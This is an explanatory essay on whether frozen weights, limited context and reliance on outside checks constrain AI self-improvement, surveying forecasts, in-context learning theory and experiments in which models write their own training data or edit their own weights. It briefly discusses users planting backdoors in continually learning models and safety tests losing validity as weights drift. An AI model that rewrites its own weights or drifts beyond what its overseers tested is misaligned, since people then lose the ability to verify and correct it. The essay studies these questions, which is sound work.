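# Frozen Weights, Finite Context and the Need for Outside Input: Do They Limit AI Self-Improvement?

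## What are the three constraints, and what counts as a model improving itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. Most of the current debate is about large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Some researchers doubt that such models could improve themselves for long, for three reasons. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while people use it, it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it depends on outside information and checks. Other researchers regard these properties as engineering choices, some of which are already changing.

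### One request, start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a test that fails whenever a date falls in February.

Long before this, a company trained the model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the piece that actually follows, and nudges the weights so that the right prediction becomes a little likelier. In symbols, one step is

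$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k g_k$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights after step $k$, $g_k$ is an estimate of the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest, and $\eta_k$ is the size of the step. Thousands of processors repeat this for weeks or months. Further rounds of training on worked examples and human ratings turn the result into a usable assistant.

Answering the programmer is a different activity called inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, normally without changing its weights. Inference does not use the equation above.

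The request first goes to a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory files and code around a model that turn it into an agent. The harness combines standing instructions, the programmer's message, the failing test and perhaps a file of notes from earlier work. Software splits all this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model scores every token that could come next, a selection rule picks one, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. A thousand-word answer takes more than a thousand of these rounds.

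Some of the tokens form a command, such as one to run the test suite. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text. All the text so far, including error messages and the model's failed attempts, has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at one time.

When the test passes and the session ends, the model's weights are the same as before. If the error messages led the model to a better fix, that was in-context learning, in which the contents of the context window change the model's behaviour but not its weights. How fixed weights make this possible is still an open theoretical problem, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory. The practical drawback is that "a prompt is gone once the task changes", as *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) puts it.

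The three constraints are then:

- **Frozen weights.** A model in use normally doesn't change its weights, so nothing it works out ends up stored there.
- **Finite context.** A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time.
- **Need for outside input.** A model depends on information and checks that it did not produce itself.

### What "outside input" means

The last of these is slippery, because people use "outside input" for at least three different things.

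One constraint is that a language model does nothing until it receives a prompt. This is a weak limit, since a harness can send a prompt every hour or feed the model's last output back in. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, explains that people disagree about this limit because they define the "system" differently. If the system is the weights alone, every prompt comes from outside, but if it is the whole workflow, a prompt written by the surrounding program is a product of the system's own computation, and only a hint from a person or some other external source counts as outside help.

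The need for new information about the world is a more serious problem. If the maintainers of a date library changed its behaviour last month, a model trained last year can't reliably deduce the change by thinking harder about old text, so the information has to come from outside the model.

Self-improvement also requires a standard for what counts as better. In the February example this is the test suite, but elsewhere it might be a proof checker or a human rating. Researchers in the field mostly still call it self-improvement when the standard is external. For example, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, states explicitly that "self" allows for teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators.

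A toy problem from Sunehag shows the difference between information and standards. A system must find a secret string of $n$ bits, and it has a program that accepts only the right string. Trying the candidates in order takes $2^n$ tests in the worst case, and each bit revealed as a hint halves that number. With 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 tests, or 1,024 if the hint covers the first ten. The system could find the string without the hint, but not without the checking program, because then nothing would distinguish the right string from a million wrong ones. Real tasks rarely come with a perfect checker, and much of the later argument depends on how imperfect a checker can be before it stops helping.

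### Which "self" is improving?

The word "self" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean a single session, one run of the model with one context window. It could mean a deployed agent, the model together with a harness whose files and tools persist between sessions. Or it could mean a model lineage, a series of models in which each helps build the next.

If the recent change to the date library caused the February bug, the model can read the new documentation and fix the test within the session, but the lesson is lost when the session closes. The frozen weights constraint applies in full here. The agent does somewhat better because it can save a note, which will help later sessions if the harness loads it. In the lineage, the lesson can enter the weights if the company adds the new documentation, and perhaps a record of the fix, to the training data for its next model. The successor then has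 information about the library in its weights from the start, even though no released model's weights ever changed.

This route is slow and expensive, and people still decide much of what goes into the training data. But it means that an argument about one session doesn't automatically apply to a lineage. Manning's *Misconceptions, Limits, and Eminent Abilities of LLMs*, a textbook chapter, comes close to assuming that it does. It concludes that "LLMs can not self-improve", partly because a trained model's parameters are static. The same chapter notes that developers can retrain a model on new data, so static parameters support that conclusion only for the model between retrainings. The chapter's other reason, that training on a model's own output adds no new information and tends to degrade quality, does apply to lineages but needs separate evidence.

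### One-off gains and recursive ones

Many changes improve an AI system without being recursive. *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, an article in Gradient Flow, a newsletter for AI practitioners, cites an experiment in which changes to the harness raised a model's pass rate from 40 to 62 percent while its weights stayed fixed. The gain is large, but it isn't evidence that the new harness was any better at redesigning harnesses.

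A formula makes the difference easier to see. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\,\Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $X$ is whatever is being improved (an answer, the weights, the harness), $\Phi$ is the feedback, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes and decides which to keep. A system can improve $X$ many times with the same $\mathcal{I}$, but recursion requires $\mathcal{I}$ itself to get better. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) applies the same test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The survey adds that the agent with the best scores today may not produce the strongest descendants.

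Sunehag's criterion is stricter and, in principle, measurable. A successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue across a sequence of systems. Releasing new models faster is weak evidence of this on its own, since a company can also do that by buying more computers.

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. His argument is about successive machines, none of which has to rewrite itself, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out. Yudkowsky (2002) introduced the term "seed AI" in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* for an AI designed for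 self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky also distinguished "weakly" from "strongly" self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing stock of material. His example is human culture, where he says knowledge grew exponentially while brains stayed about the same, so weak self-improvement can still be large. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. A frozen model that keeps adding to its own notes looks like the weak kind.

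### When is a limit fundamental?

A limit on self-improvement could come from a theorem about all learning systems, from the design of the transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models), or from how companies deploy their models. Only a limit that follows from a theorem is fully fundamental, because it would apply to every future architecture too. A limit that comes from the transformer lasts until someone builds a different network or adds something that makes up for the weakness. A deployment limit lasts until someone decides to run the model differently, which could still take a long time if the alternative is expensive or unsafe.

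Frozen weights seem to be a limit of how models are deployed, not of their architecture. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights and then did better on problems it had never seen. This doesn't settle whether such edits are worth making. Theorems that show limits on self-improvement hold only under their assumptions, so a proof about a model cut off from the world may not apply to one that can run a test suite.

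### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, November 2026), a paper about whether language models can generate valid scientific data, is a recent statement of the view that the limits are inherent. It lists eight constraints that supposedly follow from the architecture. According to the paper, a model cannot plan or backtrack within a single forward pass (the computation that yields one token), has no causal model of the world, and cannot reach anything outside its context window. Its training rewards plausible text over true text, its understanding is merely statistical, and it can only interpolate within its training data. It also has no representation of what it does and doesn't know, and, like every computer program, it faces undecidable problems.

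These are very different kinds of claim. Undecidability does come from a theorem, but the theorem applies to all computers, so it can't explain why language models in particular would fail. The paper also overstates the theorem, claiming that for some questions no finite prompt yields a correct answer. For any single yes-or-no question, some prompt will make a model print the right answer, even if nobody knows which answer is right. The theorem instead rules out a single procedure that answers all such questions correctly.

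The points about planning and context are about the transformer. Both concern a single pass or a single window, and an agent that drafts, tests and revises uses many. The authors describe the window as "a practical limit" arising from cost, and the typical range they give, 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, is out of date. In 2024, Google researchers reported retrieval tests at up to 10 million tokens. Developers choose whether to reward plausibility in training, and they can also reward code that passes its tests. The remaining four points are claims about what training on text produces, which the mathematics of next-token prediction doesn't settle.

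From these constraints the authors build a formal boundary. A task lies beyond a model's Novelty Horizon if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It requires output outside the convex hull of the training data (roughly, the region reachable by blending training examples).
- It requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode.
- It concerns information that appeared after the training data ended.

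Kimuya and colleagues argue that a model cannot cross this boundary through greater size, more data or better prompting. They think it would need changes such as causal world models, access to physical simulators and online learning.

Their evidence is one experiment. They short-circuited a low-voltage circuit fitted with protective diodes, measured it, and compared the readings with data from scripts written by a "GPT-5.2 class" model. The model clearly failed, even with the full experimental procedure in its prompt: all its voltages were below 0.3 volts, while all the real ones were above. The result they call the most striking is much weaker. In the generated data, voltage equalled current times resistance to within $10^{-17}$ ohms, against about $6 \times 10^{-3}$ ohms in the real data, and they take this as proof that the model ignored independent measurement noise. But by their own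 description, the resistance is calculated from the measured voltage and current, so the equation would hold exactly however noisy the readings were. The gap in the real data presumably comes from rounding or averaging.

The definition also doesn't specify which mathematical space the convex hull lies in, so a task might fall inside the hull or outside it depending on the space chosen. The paper says that better benchmark scores alone could never show that a model had crossed the horizon. This makes the claim very hard to refute, because any task a plain language model managed would be counted as inside the hull all along.

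In a case Sunehag describes, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a proof in September 2026 that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth forcing term, can develop a singularity in finite time. They wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million per agent. Either the proof lay inside the horizon, which then leaves room for a great deal of discovery, or the agents crossed it. Kimuya and colleagues could reply that thousands of agents exchanging messages are more than a language model, and they do say that a model coupled to a simulator would no longer be a "pure LLM". That's a fair reply, but it makes the horizon a limit on the model by itself, which is a much smaller claim than a limit on agents or lineages. Kimuya and colleagues also grant that the boundary moves as training data grow.

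Several of the paper's claims bear directly on self-improvement and need testing:

- Information outside the context window is inaccessible. This is nearly a definition for one pass of a model, and an open question for an agent that can search its own files.
- Current transformers lack, "by design", the capacity for continual learning, which means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping what was learned before.
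- Every output recombines patterns already in the training data. If so, a model that trains on its own output should gain nothing from it, however good the checker that filters that output.
- A model cannot recognise when it lacks the information to answer, which would leave the checking to somebody else.
- Performance beyond the horizon collapses abruptly, and neither scale nor more data helps.

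## Why are weights frozen during use, and what does that prevent?

Mathematically, a company could keep training a model after release by running the same update step after every conversation. Companies stop at release because a fixed model is cheaper to run, easier to test and harder for users to damage.

### Why companies stop the updates

Using the same weights for every customer saves money because of how chips generate text. To produce each token, the processors have to fetch weights from memory, which can take about as long for one conversation as for a thousand. Providers therefore batch requests, loading the weights once to generate the next token in many conversations. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, roughly estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that a large model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips fully only when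 it is generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. If every customer had a separate version of the weights, customers couldn't share a batch. A big company might have enough traffic to fill a batch alone, but Patel thinks an individual could end up with less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency.

This problem arises only if everyone gets a personal copy of the whole model. A provider could instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to train a small set of extra weights for each customer and leave the base model unchanged. Each set takes about as much memory as a short phone video, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, and Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The article adds that LoRA suits small adjustments better than large new skills. Alternatively, the provider could train one shared model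 on everybody's sessions each night, and batching would work as before. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on recent research, expects the first applications to work this way, with companies computing updates offline and sharing them among many users.

Another problem with shared updates is that what one user types can affect everyone else. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, so a model trained on a law firm's sessions might later show part of a client's contract to a stranger. The provider can keep the contract out of other customers' requests while it is only in a context window, but can't simply delete it once training has spread it across billions of weights.

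Users could also do harm on purpose. Patel asks how a lab would stop people from planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in a model that learns from all its users. Transformer gives a cruder example, in which bad actors easily persuade the model to be racist. Even well-intentioned feedback could, over enough updates, make the model lose what it learned in its original training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

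Freezing also keeps pre-release test results relevant, because the model in use has the same weights as the one the developer tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after deployment, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reported. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 conference talk, makes the same point about alignment research, where many techniques assume a single static model. Patel suggests inspecting AI companies every month or quarter instead of once before each release. That would catch slow drift, but a model that changes daily would go through about thirty versions between monthly inspections.

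Frozen weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, though. An agent that has spent six months filling a memory file is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if its weights are the same.

### Patel's case against frozen models

Because the weights are frozen, doing a job doesn't make the model itself any better at it. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave this as his main reason for doubting that human-level AI was close. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building small tools to clean up transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things and adjusting, but he had no way to get a model to do that.

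Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Each student represents a new session, and the notes represent its prompt. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel says no student will learn to play from the notes, however good they become.

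Patel accepts that models can learn from feedback within a session. When he co-wrote essays with one, its first few suggestions were bad, so he rewrote the paragraph himself and showed it the result. After that, it could make good suggestions for the next paragraph. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that AI companies were paying for large numbers of training exercises that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't imminent if they won't. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.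 Patel answers that the lab would need one custom model for its way of preparing slides and another for the next small task, while a human worker learns such tasks on the job.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. According to Transformer, he appeared on the podcast several months after the June essay and agreed with Patel that continual learning is important.

I̵t is hard to infer much from the companies' spending.

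AI labs sell models to consultants and accountants as well as using them for research, so they would have reason to teach spreadsheet skills even if models could soon learn on the job. Patel himself accepts that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools once, rather than have every customer teach it. His remaining point is that most jobs also depend on a great deal of company-specific knowledge, which no general training covers.

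Patel thinks that if the weights kept learning, copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do. He thinks this could produce something like an intelligence explosion, even with no further progress in algorithms. He also expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand rather less.

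### Could better context do the same job?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to the June essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He calls continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and Lambert sees no reason why an AI system should learn the way an employee does if it can get the same result by reading. He thought hardly anyone had given a model the material it would need. His own posts came to an estimated 500,000 tokens in total, which would have fitted into an existing context window, but he had never tried giving them all to a model. He expected better context management in 2026 and, in 2027, in-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case for long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation.

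In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Patel's examples. He argues that if a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them and load it at the start of every session. That seems right, at least for style. Mowshowitz also says he could eventually write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone, so the lesson would be stored as code. He points out that a user, unlike a music teacher, can send in "the exact same student in the same mental state" as often as they like. Because the model is frozen, the user can test a set of notes on it hundreds of times and keep revising them until they work.

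Lambert's reply does not cover harder work, such as novel biological research, which he says requires skills that models have to learn from scratch through training. If AI research is like that, better context could make a model a useful editor for Patel without giving it the skills to improve its successors.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks training could become more like human learning. In a comment on the June essay, he suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations,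 and he expected training runs of $10^{27}$ soon, or roughly 3,300 lifetimes. A model that learned as much from the same computation as the best humans do would therefore far surpass them almost at once. He expects AI systems to automate AI research before they reach that efficiency.

Patel finds that order of events very implausible, because he doesn't see how an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the learning algorithm that humans have sought for most of a century. A reader commenting on the December essay replied that the systems would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that 5 to 15 years of remaining work took 1 to 3. The reader also suggested thinking about an organisation of AI agents instead of one agent. Such an organisation could notice that it lacked a skill, build practice tasks and train on them. It might need a thousand times more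 data than a person, but it could have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

I find no decisive argument on either side.

 

The disagreement also depends on how often a company updates its model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, describes a gradual transition in which developers train the model further every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. With daily training, the weights would still be frozen during each conversation, but a lesson would reach them in a day instead of months. The harder problem would be learning enough from each lesson, which is Greenblatt's point about efficiency.

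### Reading as a temporary weight change

Lambert's position depends on how much a model can learn from reading alone. In-context learning is already fast, since a few examples can teach a model a new notation or writing style. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a 300-page book. Two theoretical results suggest that in-context learning resembles training.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied a simple case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. One way to predict the new answer is to train a small linear model, $y = Wx$. If $W$ starts at zero, one training step of size $\eta$ on the average squared error (halved, by convention) gives

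$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The second expression is the prediction after training, and a simplified attention layer can compute it directly. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares the current token with earlier ones and blends in information from those that match. Here it would compare $x$ with each $x_i$ and add up the answers, weighting each by how well its $x_i$ matches $x$.

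With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.4, training gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The attention layer computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6)$, which is also 6, without changing any of its weights. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small, simplified transformers on problems of this type, the networks ended up doing much the same calculation.

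Benoit Dherin and colleagues proved a result that doesn't require the context to consist of examples, in *Learning without Training* (2025). In a transformer block, the attention layer passes its output to another layer with weights $W$. Call the attention output $a$ when the model sees only the question, and $a + \delta$ when it also sees the context. The next layer then computes $W(a + \delta)$. It would compute exactly the same thing without the context if its weights were $W + \Delta W$, where

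$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a$ gives $Wa + W\delta$, as required. For example, if $W = 2$, $a = 3$ and $\delta = 1$, the layer gives 6 without the context and 8 with it. Raising the weight from $2$ to $8/3$ also gives 8 without the context.

The software never writes $\Delta W$ into the weights, so when the context is removed, $\delta$ becomes zero and the equivalent weight change disappears. $\Delta W$ also depends on the question, because $a$ appears in its formula. Suppose another question gives $a = 5$ and the context again adds 1. The right output is now 12, but the weight adjusted for the first question would give about 13.3. So saving the weight change from one question wouldn't necessarily reproduce the context's effect on the next.

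The algebra also works for any $\delta$, including one produced by false or irrelevant text, so it shows that reading can have the same effect as a weight change, but not that the change is an improvement. Both results are also about simplified parts of a model. Standard attention rescales its comparisons in a way that breaks the exact match with a training step, and a full model stacks dozens of blocks.

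The essay on a continual learning overhang suggests that in-context learning probably works mostly by recombining concepts a model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. Neither formula settles whether this is true. If it is, notes would work well for a client's preferences but badly for a skill that requires new concepts. Chan's talk suggests that the two kinds of learning could also help each other, since a model that uses its context to work out which task it is doing could then update its weights more selectively.

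### Forecasts, and freezing as a safety measure

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December, he said companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years.

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

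In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development, and still doubted that AIs could do whole jobs competently while relying on text files from session to session. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), also considered humans better at it than AIs. But Patel had changed his mind about competition between AI companies. The previous December, he expected competitors to copy any breakthrough quickly, so no company would gain a large lead. In August he predicted that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead.

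Amodei had come to doubt that continual learning was needed. In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he said that fixed weights had made alignment easier. He argued that millions of copies of a model meet very different situations but are all the same agent, and that learning on the job would introduce new alignment problems. He suggested that AI systems might be made safe "by not having them do continual learning". He was sceptical about an international agreement to avoid a particular path of development, but thought the idea was at least not "dead on arrival".

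This was a possibility raised in conversation, not a policy. Amodei's general position, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. But if Patel is right about the advantages of learning from deployment, a company that kept its weights frozen would give up a lot. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. With continual learning, that delay would have meant losing four months of experience.

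An agreement would also have to define what it banned. A rule against updating weights during use wouldn't stop a company from retraining its model every night on the previous day's sessions, because the weights would never change during a conversation.

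## Can a deployed model usefully change its own weights?

Continuing to train a deployed model is worthwhile only if it can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Neural networks are bad at this by default, and a network with two weights is enough to show why.

### How a network forgets

Suppose the network computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A has a single example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2, and training on it produces $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. The network is then trained on task B, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so only $w_1$ affects the answer, and training raises it to 3. The network now gets B right, but on task A it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

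The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ solve both tasks, but training on B alone did not favor that solution because it only reduced the error on B. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and most people now call it catastrophic forgetting. In a language model, each weight contributes to many abilities, so an update meant to improve one can disturb the others.

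One remedy is replay, or mixing old examples with the new ones. Training the small network on both examples together leads to the solution that works for both. But replay requires keeping the old data, and the amount to rehearse grows each time. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, call full retraining on an expanded dataset effective but too expensive to do often.

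Another remedy is to update only a few parameters, as LoRA does. In the example, training could freeze $w_1$ and $w_2$ and add a third weight, equal to 2, that acts on $x_1$ only when the input belongs to task B. This leaves task A's output unchanged, but the system needs a way to recognise which inputs belong to B. If the extra weight acts on every input, the output for task A is 4 again. Behrouz and colleagues note that repeated LoRA updates often cause forgetting too. Elastic weight consolidation is a softer version of freezing that lets every weight change but penalises changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks.

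A model can also learn from its own outputs. It writes an answer, and training either rewards the answer or corrects it token by token towards what a teacher model would have written. The teacher can be the same model with new information in its prompt, which trains the model to answer as if it had read that information. Because the model wrote the training text itself, the updates tend to disturb the rest of its behaviour less than training on unfamiliar text would.

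### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

In the SEAL system of Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a model writes the material for its own training. The main experiment used a model with 7 billion weights and short passages, each with questions about it. One round goes like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
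2. An ordinary training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers the questions without seeing the passage, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers against a key.
4. After five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the researchers train the original model to write more like the best one for each passage.

The untrained model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on the passages themselves raised this only to 33.5 percent, while fine-tuning it on its own lists raised it to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of practice at writing lists, the model reached 47.0 percent, slightly better than the 46.3 percent it reached with lists from the much larger GPT-4.1. When it had to absorb 200 passages in one training run, it reached 43.8 percent, against 41.0 percent with lists it had written before any practice. Most of the gain in that harder setting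 therefore came from rewriting the passages at all, since practice added only 2.8 percentage points.

Zweiger and colleagues also had a model with 1 billion weights choose the training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20 percent before practice to 72.5 percent after. However, the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. With a configuration designed by people, the model solved all eight.

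SEAL makes a model somewhat better at improving itself, since the model gets better at writing self-edits with practice. The gains from practice shrank after about two rounds, however, and the model controls only part of the process. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model can use self-edits to choose training data and settings, but a fixed procedure turns those self-edits into new weights.

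To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in turn and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its scores on the earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed. They did nothing to prevent forgetting, so this result is only a baseline. The method also takes a lot of compute. Each round needs 750 small training runs, which took about six hours on two high-end GPUs. It also needs questions and answers for every passage.

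### Training on the text at hand

Test-time training updates some or all of a model's weights during use, on the material at hand. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use it to read long documents. Their model can look back over only 8,000 tokens directly. After every 1,000 tokens it takes a training step on the text it has just read:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

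Here $\ell_t$ is the error in predicting token $t$, $b$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $\eta$ is the step size. A document of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates, and anything the model retains from the early pages has to persist in its weights.

Doing this to an ordinary model hardly helps. In a small experiment on a transformer with its attention layers removed, updates of this kind were only slightly better than no updates. The researchers got a large improvement by changing the original training so that it minimised the error *after* the updates:

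$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Training therefore optimizes the starting weights $W_0$ so that the model learns a lot from a few steps on a new document. With these weights, the small network did almost as well as one with full attention.

To limit forgetting, the method updates only one type of layer in the last quarter of the network, and puts a frozen layer of the same type beside each one to hold older knowledge. A version with 3 billion weights processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster than a model with full attention, and its prediction error stayed slightly lower as documents got longer. However, the method returns to $W_0$ before each new document, so the changes don't accumulate.

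*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on one hard problem at a time. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. At each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, often starting from a promising earlier one. A program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of LoRA weights. A run costs about $500.

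Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. The researchers therefore maximise

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the score and $\beta$ controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The safe strategy has a far better average, 0.5 against 0.01. With $\beta = 10$, however, it gets 5.0 on this objective and the risky one gets 5.4, so training favours the gamble.

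The method found a bound of 0.380876 for an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, slightly better than the best earlier AI system's 0.380924 (lower is better). It also wrote a GPU program that ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On a past programming contest, it scored 567,062 points, barely more than the best human's 566,997.

Forgetting doesn't matter here, because the goal is to find a solution, and nobody needs the model afterwards. If the model forgot French while learning to speed up a GPU program, the experiment would still count as a success. The method is therefore useful for research, including research on AI, but it doesn't give a deployed model a way to keep learning.

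### Google's sleep framework

The sleep framework is meant to make temporary learning permanent. It builds on nested learning, which Behrouz and others introduced in 2025. Behrouz and colleagues describe the framework in detail in their paper, and Google Research announced it to a wider audience in an October 2026 blog post, *The sleep framework*.

In an ordinary transformer, the information held in attention changes with every token, while the other layers stay frozen. Nested learning adds speeds between these two extremes with a chain of layers that update at different rates, say one every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The fast layers learn recent material, and the slower ones retain longer-lasting information. But each update to a fast layer can overwrite something the slower one hasn't yet learned.

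Sleep happens just before such an update. The software calculates the new weights for the fast layer but, before applying them, adds a small set of fresh weights to the slower layer. The teacher is the model before these changes, and the student is the model with the updated fast layer and the fresh weights. Both generate practice text, and training adjusts only the fresh weights until the student behaves like the teacher. The software then applies the update and clears the extra weights that earlier sleeps added to the fast layer. This combines all three remedies for forgetting, using self-generated text in place of stored data.

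A second phase, called dreaming, extends SEAL. The model writes practice texts about new material, and the software switches on randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software then fine-tunes copies of the model on the most promising texts and rewards the texts that raise a copy's test score. In the passage experiment, that score still comes from questions with known answers, although Behrouz and colleagues describe the process as improvement without human supervision.

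On SEAL's passage test, the best version scored 48.9 percent against SEAL's 46.7, and 46.2 against 43.2 with 200 passages. Without dreaming, it scored only about 36 percent, so consolidation contributed little on this test. A translation experiment is better evidence for consolidation. The model learned Manchu and then Kalamang, neither of which it had seen in training. Ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains when the languages came one after the other, while a model with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

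These models had between 1 and 8 billion weights, and the sequence was short, with only two languages. Behrouz and colleagues attribute forgetting to limited capacity, so each sleep adds weights. But in practice they suggest reserving the extra weights in advance, which means the slowest layer will eventually fill up. Extra capacity alone also can't prevent forgetting, since the toy network at the start of this section forgot task A even though it had capacity to spare.

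### A model that edits itself without training

All of these methods use gradients, the calculation behind ordinary training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* tests an approach without gradients. The researchers gave a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights and asked it to improve at competition mathematics by writing code that changes them.

At the start of a session, the model answers 256 practice problems, and the software reports which answers were right, which were wrong and which ran out of tokens. The model can then run Python code up to 200 times to read or replace weights. It can also request 20 runs of itself, either to answer problems or to record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The software blocks gradients and anything that trains a network. The edits affect only the copy under test, so the model doing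 the editing stays the same throughout the session.

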